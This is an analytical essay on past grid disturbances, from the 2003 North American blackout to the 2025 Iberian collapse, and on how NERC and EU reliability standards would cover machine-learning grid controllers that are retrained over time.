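There is no known case in which an official investigation blamed a learned controller for a grid disturbance. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, similarly says that industry audits show no public case of an AI agent sending destructive commands to a grid. This is weak evidence of safety, because so few learned controllers are in service. Suppose that ten of them have each run for a year without causing a disturbance. The highest rate $\lambda$ that still gives ten quiet years a 5 per cent chance comes from

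$$e^{-10\lambda} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.30$$

which is one disturbance per controller about every three years. Minor errors also rarely lead to a public investigation. If an automatic system bought too much balancing energy for an afternoon, the only trace might be a higher bill.

Conventional automation has a far longer record than machine learning controllers, and investigators have traced some of its failures second by second. Their findings are relevant to learned controllers, which would use the same measurements and run alongside the same relays.

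### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. *The August 2003 Blackout*, a student paper by Kahl and Vasovski that draws on the final report, describes how the control rooms lost their tools one after another. At 12:15 the regional coordinator's state estimator, which calculates the grid's present state from measurements, started giving inconsistent results. Nobody had told the coordinator that a line in Indiana was out of service. Staff shut the program down to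 find the problem and did not restore it until 16:04. When a large FirstEnergy generator then failed, nobody ran the N-1 analysis that would have shown how vulnerable the area had become to another failure.

At 14:14 the alarm function in FirstEnergy's energy management system stopped working, and nothing on the operators' screens showed it. A screen with no new alarms looks the same whether the grid is operating normally or the alarm program has failed. Staff restarted the system at 15:08 and it seemed to recover, but they didn't test the alarms, which still weren't working.

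Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. At least one was carrying less than its emergency rating. Neighbouring operators phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff did not recognise an emergency. Power shifted onto the 138 kV lines, and sixteen of those failed too. At 16:05:57 a relay tripped the Sammis–Star 345 kV line, which had no short circuit, because high current and low voltage had brought the measured impedance inside the relay's zone 3.

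After the Sammis–Star line tripped, the installed protection and controls could hardly have stopped the cascade, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC's report on the event. Zone 3 relays, and some zone 2 relays with similarly long settings, tripped more lines as the disturbance spread. But the operators had had an hour and 52 minutes between the loss of the alarms and the Sammis–Star trip, which was ample time to reduce the load on the area's lines, if necessary by disconnecting some customers around Cleveland.

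Investigators described the cause at two levels. The final report lists the silent alarm failure among the direct causes (The Register, 2004). NERC's report rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions of people and organisations. The task force's four main causes are also organisational: FirstEnergy didn't understand the weaknesses of its own system, didn't notice that it was deteriorating and didn't trim its trees, and the regional coordinators gave too little support. NERC's explanation is more useful for prevention, because software will sometimes stop and a utility can plan for that. A test alarm every minute, checked by a separate computer, would have exposed the failure by 14:15.

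### Frozen measurements in continental Europe

In January 2019, outdated flow data in a German control centre lowered the frequency of the continental European grid for almost two days. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a report by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, traces the problem to a telecommunication line near the Austrian border. When the line failed at 13:25 on 9 January, TenneT, one of Germany's four transmission operators, stopped receiving flow measurements from four cross-border power lines. The equipment sent a new value only when the flow changed, so a broken link looked the same as a steady flow. TenneT's load frequency controller kept using the last value it had received, an export of 723 MW.

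German wind farms were producing 34 GW at that moment. Their output later fell to 4 GW, and the flow on the four lines reversed to an import of up to 330 MW. The controller's export figure was then 1,053 MW too high, so the controller calculated a surplus that did not exist and ordered power stations to produce less.

The algebra shows why this affected the whole continent, and why it was so hard to find. Each control area $i$ adjusts its power stations to bring a quantity called the area control error to zero:

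$$ACE_i = (P_i - P_i^{sched}) + K_i\,\Delta f$$

$P_i$ is the measured export, $P_i^{sched}$ the scheduled export, $\Delta f$ the deviation of frequency from 50 Hz, and $K_i$ the area's share of the response to frequency, in megawatts per hertz. Suppose that every area succeeds, but one of them has overstated its export by $E$. The true exports of all the areas add up to zero, and so do the schedules. Adding the equations therefore leaves

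$$E + K\,\Delta f = 0, \qquad \Delta f = -\frac{E}{K}$$

where $K$ is the total for the continent, about 27,000 MW per hertz. An error of 1,053 MW lowers the frequency by 0.039 Hz, and it does so while every control area's own figures show perfect balance. ENTSO-E reports a deviation of up to 0.060 Hz, averaging 0.030, so other imbalances probably added to the error at the worst moments.

A deviation of this size does no damage by itself, but it uses up reserves. Europe's fastest reserve is about 3,000 MW and responds in proportion to frequency, reaching full output at a deviation of 0.2 Hz. At 0.06 Hz, about 900 MW of it was already in use. At 21:02 on 10 January, a second, ordinary disturbance added to the deviation. Electricity markets trade in hourly blocks, so many power stations change output on the hour while demand changes smoothly, and the frequency dips or rises for several minutes.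 This time it fell to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006. France automatically disconnected industrial customers contracted for this purpose, which reduced demand by 1,250 MW within five seconds and 1,700 MW within thirty. Almost all of the fast reserve was in use by then, and the grid could not have absorbed another large outage without disconnecting more customers.

The French scheme and the fast reserve worked, but the checks on the measurements failed. TenneT's controller was supposed to receive two separate readings of each flow, but equipment in the control centre was copying a single reading into both channels. The operators who monitor frequency for the continent noticed the deviation after more than 20 hours and asked TenneT to check its controller's inputs. The first and second values agreed because they were copies of the same reading. That night TenneT phoned its neighbours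 to compare flows, and these also matched, because staff read out values from measuring points that the controller was not using. TenneT did not compare the controller's inputs with the correct flows in its main monitoring system until the next morning. It fixed the error at 09:37, after 44 hours.

ENTSO-E's follow-up report, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, explains that such a deviation is usually small and becomes a security problem only in combination with something else. This one was too small for the alarms to catch, because the procedures for this kind of deviation had no criterion for anything under 0.05 Hz.

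### A faulty voltage measurement in Florida

Seven minutes after TenneT fixed its data, an unrelated fault in Florida caused oscillations across the whole eastern North American grid. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) attributes the oscillations to one loose connection at a gas-fired power plant.

The plant's steam turbine had a control to stop it from spinning too fast. If a generator suddenly loses its load, the steam keeps driving the turbine, which accelerates dangerously. The control therefore compared the power of the steam with the generator's electrical output, and shut a set of valves if they differed by more than 20 per cent. The loose connection removed one of the voltage measurements the plant used to calculate its output. If the calculation added up the three phases, losing one would have cut the result by a third, enough to exceed the threshold.

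The valves shut and output dropped. Steam and electrical power were then both close to zero, so the mismatch disappeared, and the valves reopened after a preset time. Output rose, the mismatch returned and the valves shut again. This cycle repeated about every four seconds and made the plant's output swing by about 200 MW.

Large grids have natural frequencies, at which groups of distant generators swing against each other like weights on a spring. One of the eastern grid's is close to 0.25 Hz, or one swing every four seconds, and Florida is a sensitive place to disturb it. Power flows swung by about 50 MW as far away as New England. For a simple oscillator pushed at its natural frequency, the response is larger than the response to a slow push of the same size by a factor of

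$$\frac{1}{2\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. NERC measured a ratio of 12.9 per cent just after the event, which gives a factor of about 4. With a ratio of 3 per cent it would have been about 17. Even so, the swings in voltage at one 230 kV substation doubled from 4 to 8 kV during the event, although the plant's own swings stayed constant, and NERC couldn't explain why.

As in Germany, the plant's redundancy against bad measurements was only apparent. Three devices calculated the output and the control system required two of them to agree, but all three took their voltage from the same instrument transformer. If three independent inputs are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, at least two are wrong together about 0.03 per cent of the time. If the devices share one such input, all three give the same wrong result 1 per cent of the time, more than 30 times as often.

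The plant's relays took their measurements from different transformers, so the bad input didn't affect them. Engineers want this independence, but it also meant that none of them disconnected the turbine, and a person had to do it. The operators received several alarms but could not see the one that showed the cause, and spent 18 minutes troubleshooting before the plant's superintendent shut the turbine down. Outside the plant, the coordinators' telephone hotline was out of order, so they called one another individually and passed on some wrong information. They did not confirm the source until several hours later. Some generators elsewhere came off automatic generation control in an attempt to stop the swings, but this had no effect. The plant had recorded odd spikes in its output every few weeks since August 2018, but this warning came too rarely for anyone to think it serious.

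### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California burned under several major transmission lines and caused fifteen short circuits. After one of them, at 11:45, solar farms across the region lost 1,178 MW of output. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) stresses that the fault had not disconnected any of these farms. Relays cleared it correctly in 42 milliseconds, and the farms' inverters then reduced their output automatically.

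The largest part of the loss, about 700 MW, came from inverters whose controls calculated a frequency below 57 Hz. The lowest actual frequency was 59.867 Hz. An inverter gets the frequency from how fast the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can make the wave jump. If the wave jumps by an angle $\Delta\varphi$, in degrees, during a measurement lasting $\Delta t$ seconds, the result is wrong by

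$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\varphi}{360 \times \Delta t}$$

A backward phase jump of only 10.8 degrees makes a 60 Hz signal measure as 57 Hz over 10 milliseconds. These inverters tripped after 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz and stayed off for about five minutes. Inverter manufacturers had read a table in a NERC standard as requiring an immediate trip at 57 Hz, but NERC meant only to permit one. The manufacturer of these inverters agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, which is far longer than any short circuit lasts.

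Another 450 MW of the lost output came from inverters that stop feeding in current when the voltage is below 0.9 per unit. They stayed connected but took about two minutes to return to full output. Some owners and manufacturers did not count this as tripping, so they considered it acceptable even at voltages where the standard forbids tripping. A further 100 MW tripped on excess current inside the inverters, and the manufacturers had not yet found the cause.

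Other generators made up the shortfall, and the frequency recovered in about seven minutes. Planning was the safeguard that failed. Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they found seven similar losses over the following nine months. Simulations then showed that a single transmission fault could lower the voltage below 0.9 per unit at about 7,200 MW of inverters, six times the amount lost in the fire. NERC calculated that the inverters would have to restore their output within five seconds to avoid load shedding with a safe margin.

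The investigation also shows a good way to diagnose a controller whose code is not public. Manufacturers played recordings of the fault from nearby substations into their inverters, and one inverter model calculated a frequency close to its trip setting. Fixing one setting did not end the wider problem. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* analyses four more cases from 2024, including a loss of 1,046 MW of wind and solar output in March. Relays had cleared the original fault correctly in all four.

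### Data centres in Virginia

Protection systems can also disconnect too much demand. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia, and data centres in the area cut their demand by about 1,500 MW. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the data centres' own controls moved them to backup power, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of the demand.

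Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities reconnect a line automatically after it trips. This line was set to try three times. The broken arrester was a permanent fault, and because the later attempts were staggered between the two ends of the line, the area had six dips in voltage:

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
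| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Each dip lowered the voltage to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit. A data centre's batteries can easily cover a 66-millisecond dip. But many data centres also had a control that counted the dips, typically moving the whole site to backup power after three within a minute and keeping it there until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

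Either side could have avoided this with a small change, but neither knew the other's settings. No minute contained more than four dips, so a control set to act on the fifth dip in a minute would not have acted. If the utility had left just over a minute between its reconnection attempts, no minute would have contained more than two dips. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but the voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to lower it.

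A similar event followed in February 2025. A much larger one occurred on 22 July 2026, when a 230 kV line failed in northern Virginia and relays again cleared the fault correctly. According to PJM's preliminary findings, data centres disconnected 2,970 MW, and the voltage then rose so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. PJM restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes.

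The chair of PJM's operating committee said that the data centres are too sensitive to voltage. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia argues that the cause in 2024 was two uncoordinated protection schemes. Savalia is probably right about 2024, when most of the load stayed on through the first two voltage dips. But a control that counts dips cannot explain why 2,970 MW disconnected after a single fault in 2026, so PJM's explanation fits that event better. Savalia adds that no single setting was wrong. The problem grew because companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, and thousands of devices now respond to the same dip at the same moment.

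### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. A 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the report gives losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

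According to ENTSO-E (2026), the panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the failure, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that rapidly reduced output or disconnected. Washington State University (WSU), whose researchers supplied an analysis tool to the investigators, describes the sequence of events. A forced oscillation resonated with one of the grid's natural frequencies, as in Florida six years earlier, and caused large swings between Spain and France. After operators took steps to damp the swings, the voltage rose above acceptable limits and power stations began to disconnect automatically.

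Many power stations absorb reactive power, which holds the voltage down. When one disconnects because the voltage is too high, that absorption stops and the voltage rises further for the rest. As a rough model, suppose that each megawatt lost leads to the loss of another $g$ megawatts. An initial loss $L_0$ then grows to

$$L = L_0\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{L_0}{1-g}$$

if $g$ is below 1, and keeps growing if it is not. In Virginia in 2026, where the loss of data centres also raised the voltage, the second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first, and the process died out. In Spain, Reliamag's *How Spain May Have Ignored Root Cause Failure Analysis in Its Blackout*, which follows the system operator's sequence of events, lists a loss of 355 MW in Granada and then, within seconds, more than 1 GW at several sites. That is a ratio of nearly 3.

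Under-frequency load shedding operated as generation disappeared, but it could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so this last automatic safeguard eased the shortage of generation but added to the overvoltage.

Red Eléctrica (the system operator) and the Spanish utilities have blamed each other. Red Eléctrica says that many power stations had wrongly set protection, because they disconnected while the transmission voltage was still below 435 kV, a level they should have tolerated. The utilities say that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional power stations to control the voltage that day. Both explanations can be true, as can a third. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that small solar installations were sensitive to high voltage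 even while the transmission voltage was acceptable. For example, 430 kV on a 400 kV grid is 1.075 per unit. If a step-down transformer adds 5 per cent to the per-unit voltage, an inverter measures 1.13 per unit and may trip as its owner intended.

The panel's list of causes includes both poor voltage control and generator disconnections, so it supports neither side completely. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the inability to control overvoltage a key factor. But ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) states that its purpose was to find the technical causes and recommend improvements. A technical analysis cannot settle who should have absorbed the reactive power or who should pay for the damage, because those questions are about contracts and Spanish rules.

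### How learning would change these failures

No investigator has tested a learned controller on these events, so the following judgements are inferences from how such controllers work.

The effects of bad measurements would be harder to trace with a machine learning controller, though bad measurements would probably be no more common. TenneT's controller used the frozen flow in a simple sum, so a 1 MW error in the input produced a 1 MW error in the result. A neural network may respond strongly or hardly at all to a frozen value, and its training data probably contained none. Engineers could still find the fault by replaying the inputs, as the inverter manufacturers did, if they had recorded what the controller actually received rather than the correct values from another system.

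Machine learning monitors could make such failures rarer. A model that predicts each flow from the flows around it could detect a reading that drifts slowly from the true value. Simpler checks, such as an alarm for any flow that stays exactly constant for ten minutes, would have been enough for the faults that actually happened. In Ohio in 2003, a learned monitor would have helped only if it had been independent of the energy management system that ran the alarms.

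If developers trained a controller on a model of one power plant connected to a fixed grid, an oscillation like the one in Florida would be more likely and harder to prevent. The four-second cycle in the turbine control came from a timer, so after the event NERC could recommend that timers in the eastern grid avoid periods between 3.3 and 6.5 seconds. An engineer can check a timer's period in a minute. A learned policy has no such timer and might produce a cycle only when the grid is in a particular state, so the developer would have to search for cycles in simulation.

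The greatest added risk is probably that a thousand sites will run one supplier's policy and fail together, as the inverters in California did. Training a separate policy for each site would reduce this risk, since Shi and colleagues' agents behaved differently even with the same reward. But someone would then have to test a thousand policies, and most buyers would prefer a policy that has already passed its tests.

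The training objective of a data centre's controller could make grid failures worse. Switching to backup power unnecessarily costs the owner almost nothing, while a dropped server is expensive. A controller trained only on the owner's costs would therefore learn to disconnect from the grid at the first sign of a disturbance. Its reward would need a term for the effect on everyone else, which the owner has little reason to add.

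Machine learning has a mixed effect on planning models. Once planners knew that data centres disconnect after three dips in a minute, they could quickly add that rule to their simulations. Nobody can summarise a neural network in one line. But a supplier willing to share its network could give planners a copy to run in their simulations, which would be more accurate than a written description of a conventional control. The simulators used to train controllers have the same gaps as planning models. If a simulator leaves out data centres that disconnect after three dips, a policy trained on it will not have been trained on an instant loss of 1,260 MW of demand.

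A policy that saves money by loading lines more heavily or running voltages higher would make events like those in Ohio and Spain more likely. So would a controller that damps oscillations but is not penalized for the voltage rise that follows. A controller with the right objective could instead make voltage collapse less likely. The Iberian cascade was too fast for telephone calls but slow enough for a computer to order hundreds of power stations to absorb more reactive power. Conventional voltage regulators at those stations could do much of this, and engineers already know how to test them.

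## What grid reliability rules require of automatic controls

Grid companies already work under binding rules, many of them adopted in response to failures like these. The rules were written with conventional automation in mind, so how far they cover a learned controller depends on what the controller does and how a standard defines it.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

Under section 215 of the US Federal Power Act, NERC develops reliability standards, on which the industry votes, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. NERC can then enforce a standard under FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce it independently, according to FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a given subject by a deadline. Regional bodies such as Texas RE do most of the compliance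 checking. Fines can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day.

The standards bind companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, generally at 100 kV and above. They place no duties on suppliers that sell these companies machine learning controllers, and they don't cover most distribution grids. Canadian provinces adopt the standards separately, so effective dates can differ. For example, a standard on assessing near-term energy shortages takes effect in the United States on 1 April 2027, according to Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026), and in New Brunswick six months later, according to NBEUB's *Reliability Standards*.

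In the European Union, the association of transmission operators drafts most of the rules, the EU agency for energy regulators reviews them, and the European Commission adopts them as law that applies directly in every member state. The 2017 System Operation Guideline covers how transmission operators run the grid. A 2016 network code sets out what new generators must be able to do. National regulators enforce both, and each country sets its own penalties.

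### One learned controller under the NERC standards

Suppose that a US utility replaces its automatic generation control with a learned controller, like the one Mohamed and colleagues tested, and that the supplier retrains it every month. These are the main rules the utility would have to consider:

| Rule group | Current version | Main duty | Fit with the learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning studies | TPL-001-5.1 | Simulate single and multiple failures every year and plan corrections | Weak: fault simulations usually leave this control out |
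| Operating limits | FAC-011-4, TOP-001-6 | Set limits and assess the grid at least every 30 minutes | Good: the limits apply whatever moved the power flows |
| Remedial action schemes | PRC-012-2 | Outside review before service, then periodic tests | None: the definition excludes generation control |
| Relay maintenance | PRC-005-6 | Test protection at set intervals | None, unless the controller is part of the protection |
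| Misoperations | PRC-004-6 | Investigate wrong trips and failures to trip | None: a wrong set-point is not a trip |
| Operator certification | PER-003-2 | Staff real-time positions with certified people | Covers the supervisor only |
| Model validation | MOD-026-2 | Check models of generators and their controls against measurements | Covers controls at the power station, not the central loop |
| Cyber security changes | CIP-010-4 | Record software and authorise changes | Applies, but tests security and not control quality |

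Of the reliability rules, the operating rules fit machine learning controllers best. If a controller raises output at the wrong power stations and a line could no longer survive the next failure, the transmission operator has to correct this, whatever software caused it. But the rules only require the grid to be assessed every 30 minutes, and a controller that sends a command every four seconds sends 450 in that time, so a utility would need to assess the grid far more often.

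The planning standard requires engineers to simulate how automatic devices, such as generators' voltage regulators, would respond to a fault. The simulation would have to include a learned voltage regulator at a power station. Automatic generation control is too slow to matter much in the first seconds after a fault. The next version of the standard, TPL-001-6, passed its final ballot on 23 July 2026 and went to NERC's board, according to Texas RE.

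The rule on misoperations leaves a larger gap. When a relay trips a circuit breaker on the high-voltage grid, its owner has 120 days to determine whether the trip was correct. Nobody has to investigate a learned controller that sends a wrong set-point, unless the consequences are serious enough to require reporting under another standard. A newer rule, PRC-030-1, could serve as a model. Since 1 October 2026 it has required owners of large solar farms, wind farms and batteries to analyse unexpected changes in output, whichever device caused them.

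NERC has no certification exam for software, and if the controller takes over work in the control room, the utility still needs a certified person in the position. This is consistent with the NERC white paper's recommendation that people make the final decisions. The certificate shows that the person understands grid operation, but it is not evidence that they understand this particular controller.

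### Why it is not a remedial action scheme

A remedial action scheme is reviewed more closely before use than any other control in the table. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), an early draft of PRC-012-2, states that its purpose is to prevent "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks". The owner describes the scheme's conditions, actions and logic to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a whole region. The coordinator normally has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve any problems before putting the scheme into service. Planners then evaluate the scheme at least every five years. The owner tests it at least every six years, or every twelve if its possible impact is limited. Coyne gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first six-year tests.

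The learned controller would be exempt from this review. NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically corrects them. The definition has 14 exclusions, the last of which covers generator controls, including automatic generation control, voltage regulation and speed governing. NERC's *“Remedial Action Scheme” Definition Development* (2014) explains that the previous definition was so broad that it could have included ordinary voltage regulators, which would then have had to meet redundancy requirements. It also describes the excluded generator controls as "traditional", so a regulator might be able to argue that a neural network is different. However, that word is not in the definition itself, so the exclusion most likely applies to learned versions too.

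Many learned voltage controllers would also be exempt. One exclusion covers equipment that remotely switches capacitors and reactors in place of an operator. The drafters reasoned that such a controller works in all conditions, for example to minimise losses, rather than responding to a predetermined condition. Another exclusion covers automatic sequences that an operator starts by hand, so a tool that carries out a switching plan after approval is also exempt.

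Learned switching of transmission lines is harder to classify. The definition lists reconfiguring the grid as one of its actions, and the drafters wrote that even switching within one substation can merit this review. They also made clear that control-room software counts, whatever platform it runs on, if it detects predetermined conditions and acts on them. But a learned policy has no list of predetermined conditions, so a supplier could argue that it needs no review, which would be a perverse reason to exempt it. The argument fails if the software activates the policy only when a line passes a set loading, such as 95 per cent, as some competition entries do, because that threshold is a predetermined condition.

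### What applies to generation control instead

The balancing standards apply in full to the learned controller. BAL-005-1 covers its inputs. It requires the utility to collect measurements at least every six seconds and to keep the system that calculates the area control error available 99.5 per cent of the year, which permits almost 44 hours of outages. Frozen data like TenneT's might not count as an outage, because the calculation keeps running.

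BAL-001-2 grades the result. With $K$ the area's share of the response to frequency, as in the earlier equation for the area control error ($ACE$), the utility calculates

$$C = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \times \text{average of } \left(\frac{ACE}{K} \times \Delta f\right)$$

from one-minute values over 12 months, and $C$ must not exceed 1. The constant $\varepsilon$ is 0.018 Hz in the eastern grid. The product in brackets is positive when the area's error pushes the frequency further from 60 Hz and negative when it helps. Whenever the error is making the frequency worse, there is also a limit on its size:

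$$|ACE| \le K\,\frac{(3\varepsilon)^2}{|\Delta f|}$$

The area may not exceed this limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. If $K$ is 2,000 MW per hertz and the frequency is 0.05 Hz low, the limit is a shortfall of about 117 MW.

BAL-002-3 and BAL-003-2 add requirements for recovering from a sudden loss of generation and for responding to changes in frequency. None of the four standards requires anyone outside the utility to examine the controller before use. The closest thing to an advance check is a certification review, which NERC and its regional bodies can conduct when a company changes its energy management system in ways that materially affect its operators' tools.

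### What retraining does to the rules

Several of the standards assume that an engineer can write down a control's logic, put it into a simulation, and test the control years later to confirm that it still works the same way. A learned controller can meet these assumptions when it is approved, but each retraining violates some of them.

Under PRC-012-2, a change to a scheme's logic requires a new review unless it only corrects an error. If NERC applied this rule to learned controllers, monthly retraining would produce four newer versions during a single review and 72 between six-year tests.

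Model validation has the same problem. MOD-026-2 took effect on 1 April 2026, but under Coyne's timetable owners have until April 2029 to comply with most of it, and the regular checks can be ten years apart. The previous standard gave a generator's owner 180 days to send planners new data, or a plan for getting it, after a change that altered the voltage control's response, including a software change. If a controller were retrained monthly, planners on that schedule would always be studying a model several versions old.

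A maintenance technician can check a conventional relay by comparing a short list of settings with the approved values. A learned relay may have thousands of weights. The technician can check that the file is identical to the approved one, but cannot tell from reading the weights whether the relay would trip for a particular fault. Retraining can also go unreported. VAR-002-4.1 requires a power station to tell the transmission operator within 30 minutes when a voltage regulator's status changes, for example when it goes out of service. A retrained regulator stays in service, so its response could change without triggering this notice.

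CIP-010-4 requires companies to record the software on important control systems and authorise every change to it, but it is unclear whether a file of neural-network weights counts as custom software or as data. If it counts as data, a utility could replace the entire policy without changing its software record. Even if it counts as software, the required tests only check whether the change weakens security, so a retrained policy could pass them all and still control the grid badly. CIP-010-5 replaces this version on 1 July 2028.

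One solution is to freeze the policy between reviews, which gives up some of the benefit of retraining. A better one is to review the parts that stay fixed: the safety filter, the range of permitted commands, the maximum rate of change and the fallback controller. In the earlier example of a controller that could move three generators' set-points by at most 0.01 per unit, planners could simulate the extremes of that range and ignore the neural network. They would also have to study rapid movement between the extremes, because a policy can cause an oscillation without leaving its permitted range. If the supplier retrained the policy but kept the same limits, the study would still apply.

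NERC does not appear to be working on such a rule, judging by its public list of projects. Coyne's August list of projects open for ballot or comment includes none on AI controllers, although one on outside cloud services could matter if a supplier hosts the model. According to Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, NERC's standards committee discontinued at least a dozen lower-priority projects that month, including revisions of PRC-005-6 and VAR-002-4.1. It intends to reconsider them under a new process for writing standards.

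### Are performance rules enough?

One could reasonably object that the utility must already keep the grid within limits, whatever software it uses. A rule about results does not go out of date when the technology changes, and it lets the utility, which knows its own grid, choose the method. If a learned controller performs badly, the utility violates BAL-001-2 and faces penalties. Requiring a special review could also keep a poor conventional controller in service while a better learned one waits for approval.

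This works well for frequent, small errors, because they soon affect the averages. It works poorly for rare, large ones. Suppose that the learned controller normally achieves $C$ = 0.50, comfortably within the limit of 1. One evening it orders power stations down by mistake, and for 20 minutes the area is 1,500 MW short while the frequency is 0.05 Hz low. Each of those minutes scores

$$\frac{1{,}500}{2{,}000} \times \frac{0.05}{0.018^2} \approx 116$$

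but a year has 525,600 minutes, so the annual figure only rises from 0.500 to 0.504. The shortfall was nearly 13 times the 117 MW limit, but it ended within 30 minutes, so the utility complied with that rule too. Meanwhile, about 1,400 MW of unscheduled power flowed in from neighbouring areas, and the lines carrying it might not have survived another failure.

The operating limits would apply to those lines. They are the best part of the objection because they require the operator to consider the next failure before it happens, but they still depend on someone noticing and correcting the problem in time. A fine after a blackout gives other utilities a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help customers who have already lost power.

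NERC's newest rule for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, PRC-029-1, combines the two approaches. It took effect on 1 October 2026 and requires these plants to keep operating through brief voltage and frequency disturbances. Coyne explains that owners must provide evidence, such as simulations and control settings, that a plant's design can do this, and must keep recordings of real disturbances to show that the plant did. Both requirements would suit learned controllers, because the design evidence could reveal a rare error before it happens and the recordings would show whether the simulations were right.

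### Europe prescribes the formula

European law is more specific about frequency control. In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, the System Operation Guideline requires the controller that activates automatic reserves to have "proportional-integral behaviour". In its simplest form, this means that it calculates

$$u = -\beta\,e - \frac{1}{T}\int e\,dt$$

where $e$ is the area control error, $u$ the change in output that it orders, and $\beta$ and $T$ are settings. With $\beta$ = 0.2 and $T$ = 100 seconds, a surplus of 100 MW makes the controller lower output by 20 MW at once and by another 1 MW for every second that the surplus lasts.

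A neural network that replaced this formula would probably break the guideline even if it controlled frequency better. A learned program could still adjust the formula's two settings. It could also decide when to activate the slower, manual reserves, as Swissgrid's autopilot does. Engineers can write down, model and retest a controller that uses the formula, so the rule avoids most of the problems with retraining, but it does not protect against bad inputs such as TenneT's frozen data.

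The guideline's performance targets allow the frequency in continental Europe to be more than 0.05 Hz from normal for at most 15,000 minutes a year, about 3 per cent of the time. The guideline also makes the N-1 criterion a legal duty and requires each transmission operator to train and certify its own control-room staff. Operators that use remedial action schemes must assess what would happen if a scheme worked incorrectly, and must coordinate the scheme with affected neighbours.

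For power stations, the 2016 code requires owners to tell the grid operator before they make a technical change that could affect compliance. The owner and the operator must also agree on changes to control settings that matter for the grid's stability. Owners of larger plants must provide simulation models on request. These duties fit a learned voltage regulator better than the American ones do, because the owner has to give notice before the change. But an owner could decide that routine retraining does not affect compliance and not report it. Cyber security has its own EU code, adopted in 2024, and the EU AI Act applies separately.

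### How the rules are catching up with data centres

Regulators can respond quickly when new equipment has automatic behaviour that nobody modelled, as they have with data centres. NERC has analysed many sudden losses of computing load since 2022, including the one in Virginia in 2024, and planning studies predicted none of them. In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies a list of recommended practices. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads, so NERC issued its highest level of alert, which it had used only twice before.

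NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains the draft of this Level 3 alert, which NERC scheduled for 4 May 2026. It has seven "essential actions". The last column of the table is an inference about what each would mean for a learned controller:

| Action in the alert | Equivalent for a learned controller |
|---|---|
| Planners list the modelling data and settings they need from each site | A copy of the policy and filter that planners can run |
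| Planners study stability margins at least once a year | A yearly study of the worst commands the filter permits |
| Planners widen the definition of a "qualified change" that triggers new studies | Treating each retraining as a change |
| Grid owners set up a commissioning process | Staged trials before full authority |
| Planners and owners correct the grid so that routine faults do not cost customers their supply | Tests of the policy's response to routine faults |
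| Grid owners install fault recorders | Logs of every input and command |
| Operators set up direct communication with each site | A contact who can disconnect the controller |

The data request covers a site's lowest and highest consumption, how fast its demand can change, and the conditions under which it moves to backup power and returns to the grid. The new definition of a qualified change should include changes to settings as well as growth in demand, so a data centre that altered only its control software could trigger a new study. The rules for learned controllers lack this principle.

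The draft alert gave grid companies until 11 May to acknowledge it and until 3 August to answer 30 questions about what they had done. They had to reply, but faced no penalty for not taking the actions it listed. The alert went only to grid companies because data centres were not on NERC's register.

On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by 31 December 2026, because it wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines provide. NERC drafted three standards. Mali explains that CLO-001-1 covers connection studies, commissioning and modelling data; CLO-002-1 covers operating data and instructions; and CLO-003-1 covers protection and the recording of disturbances. NERC (2026) also posted new versions of two standards on connecting facilities to the grid. Changes to NERC's rules of procedure would add data centre owners and operators to its register for the first time.

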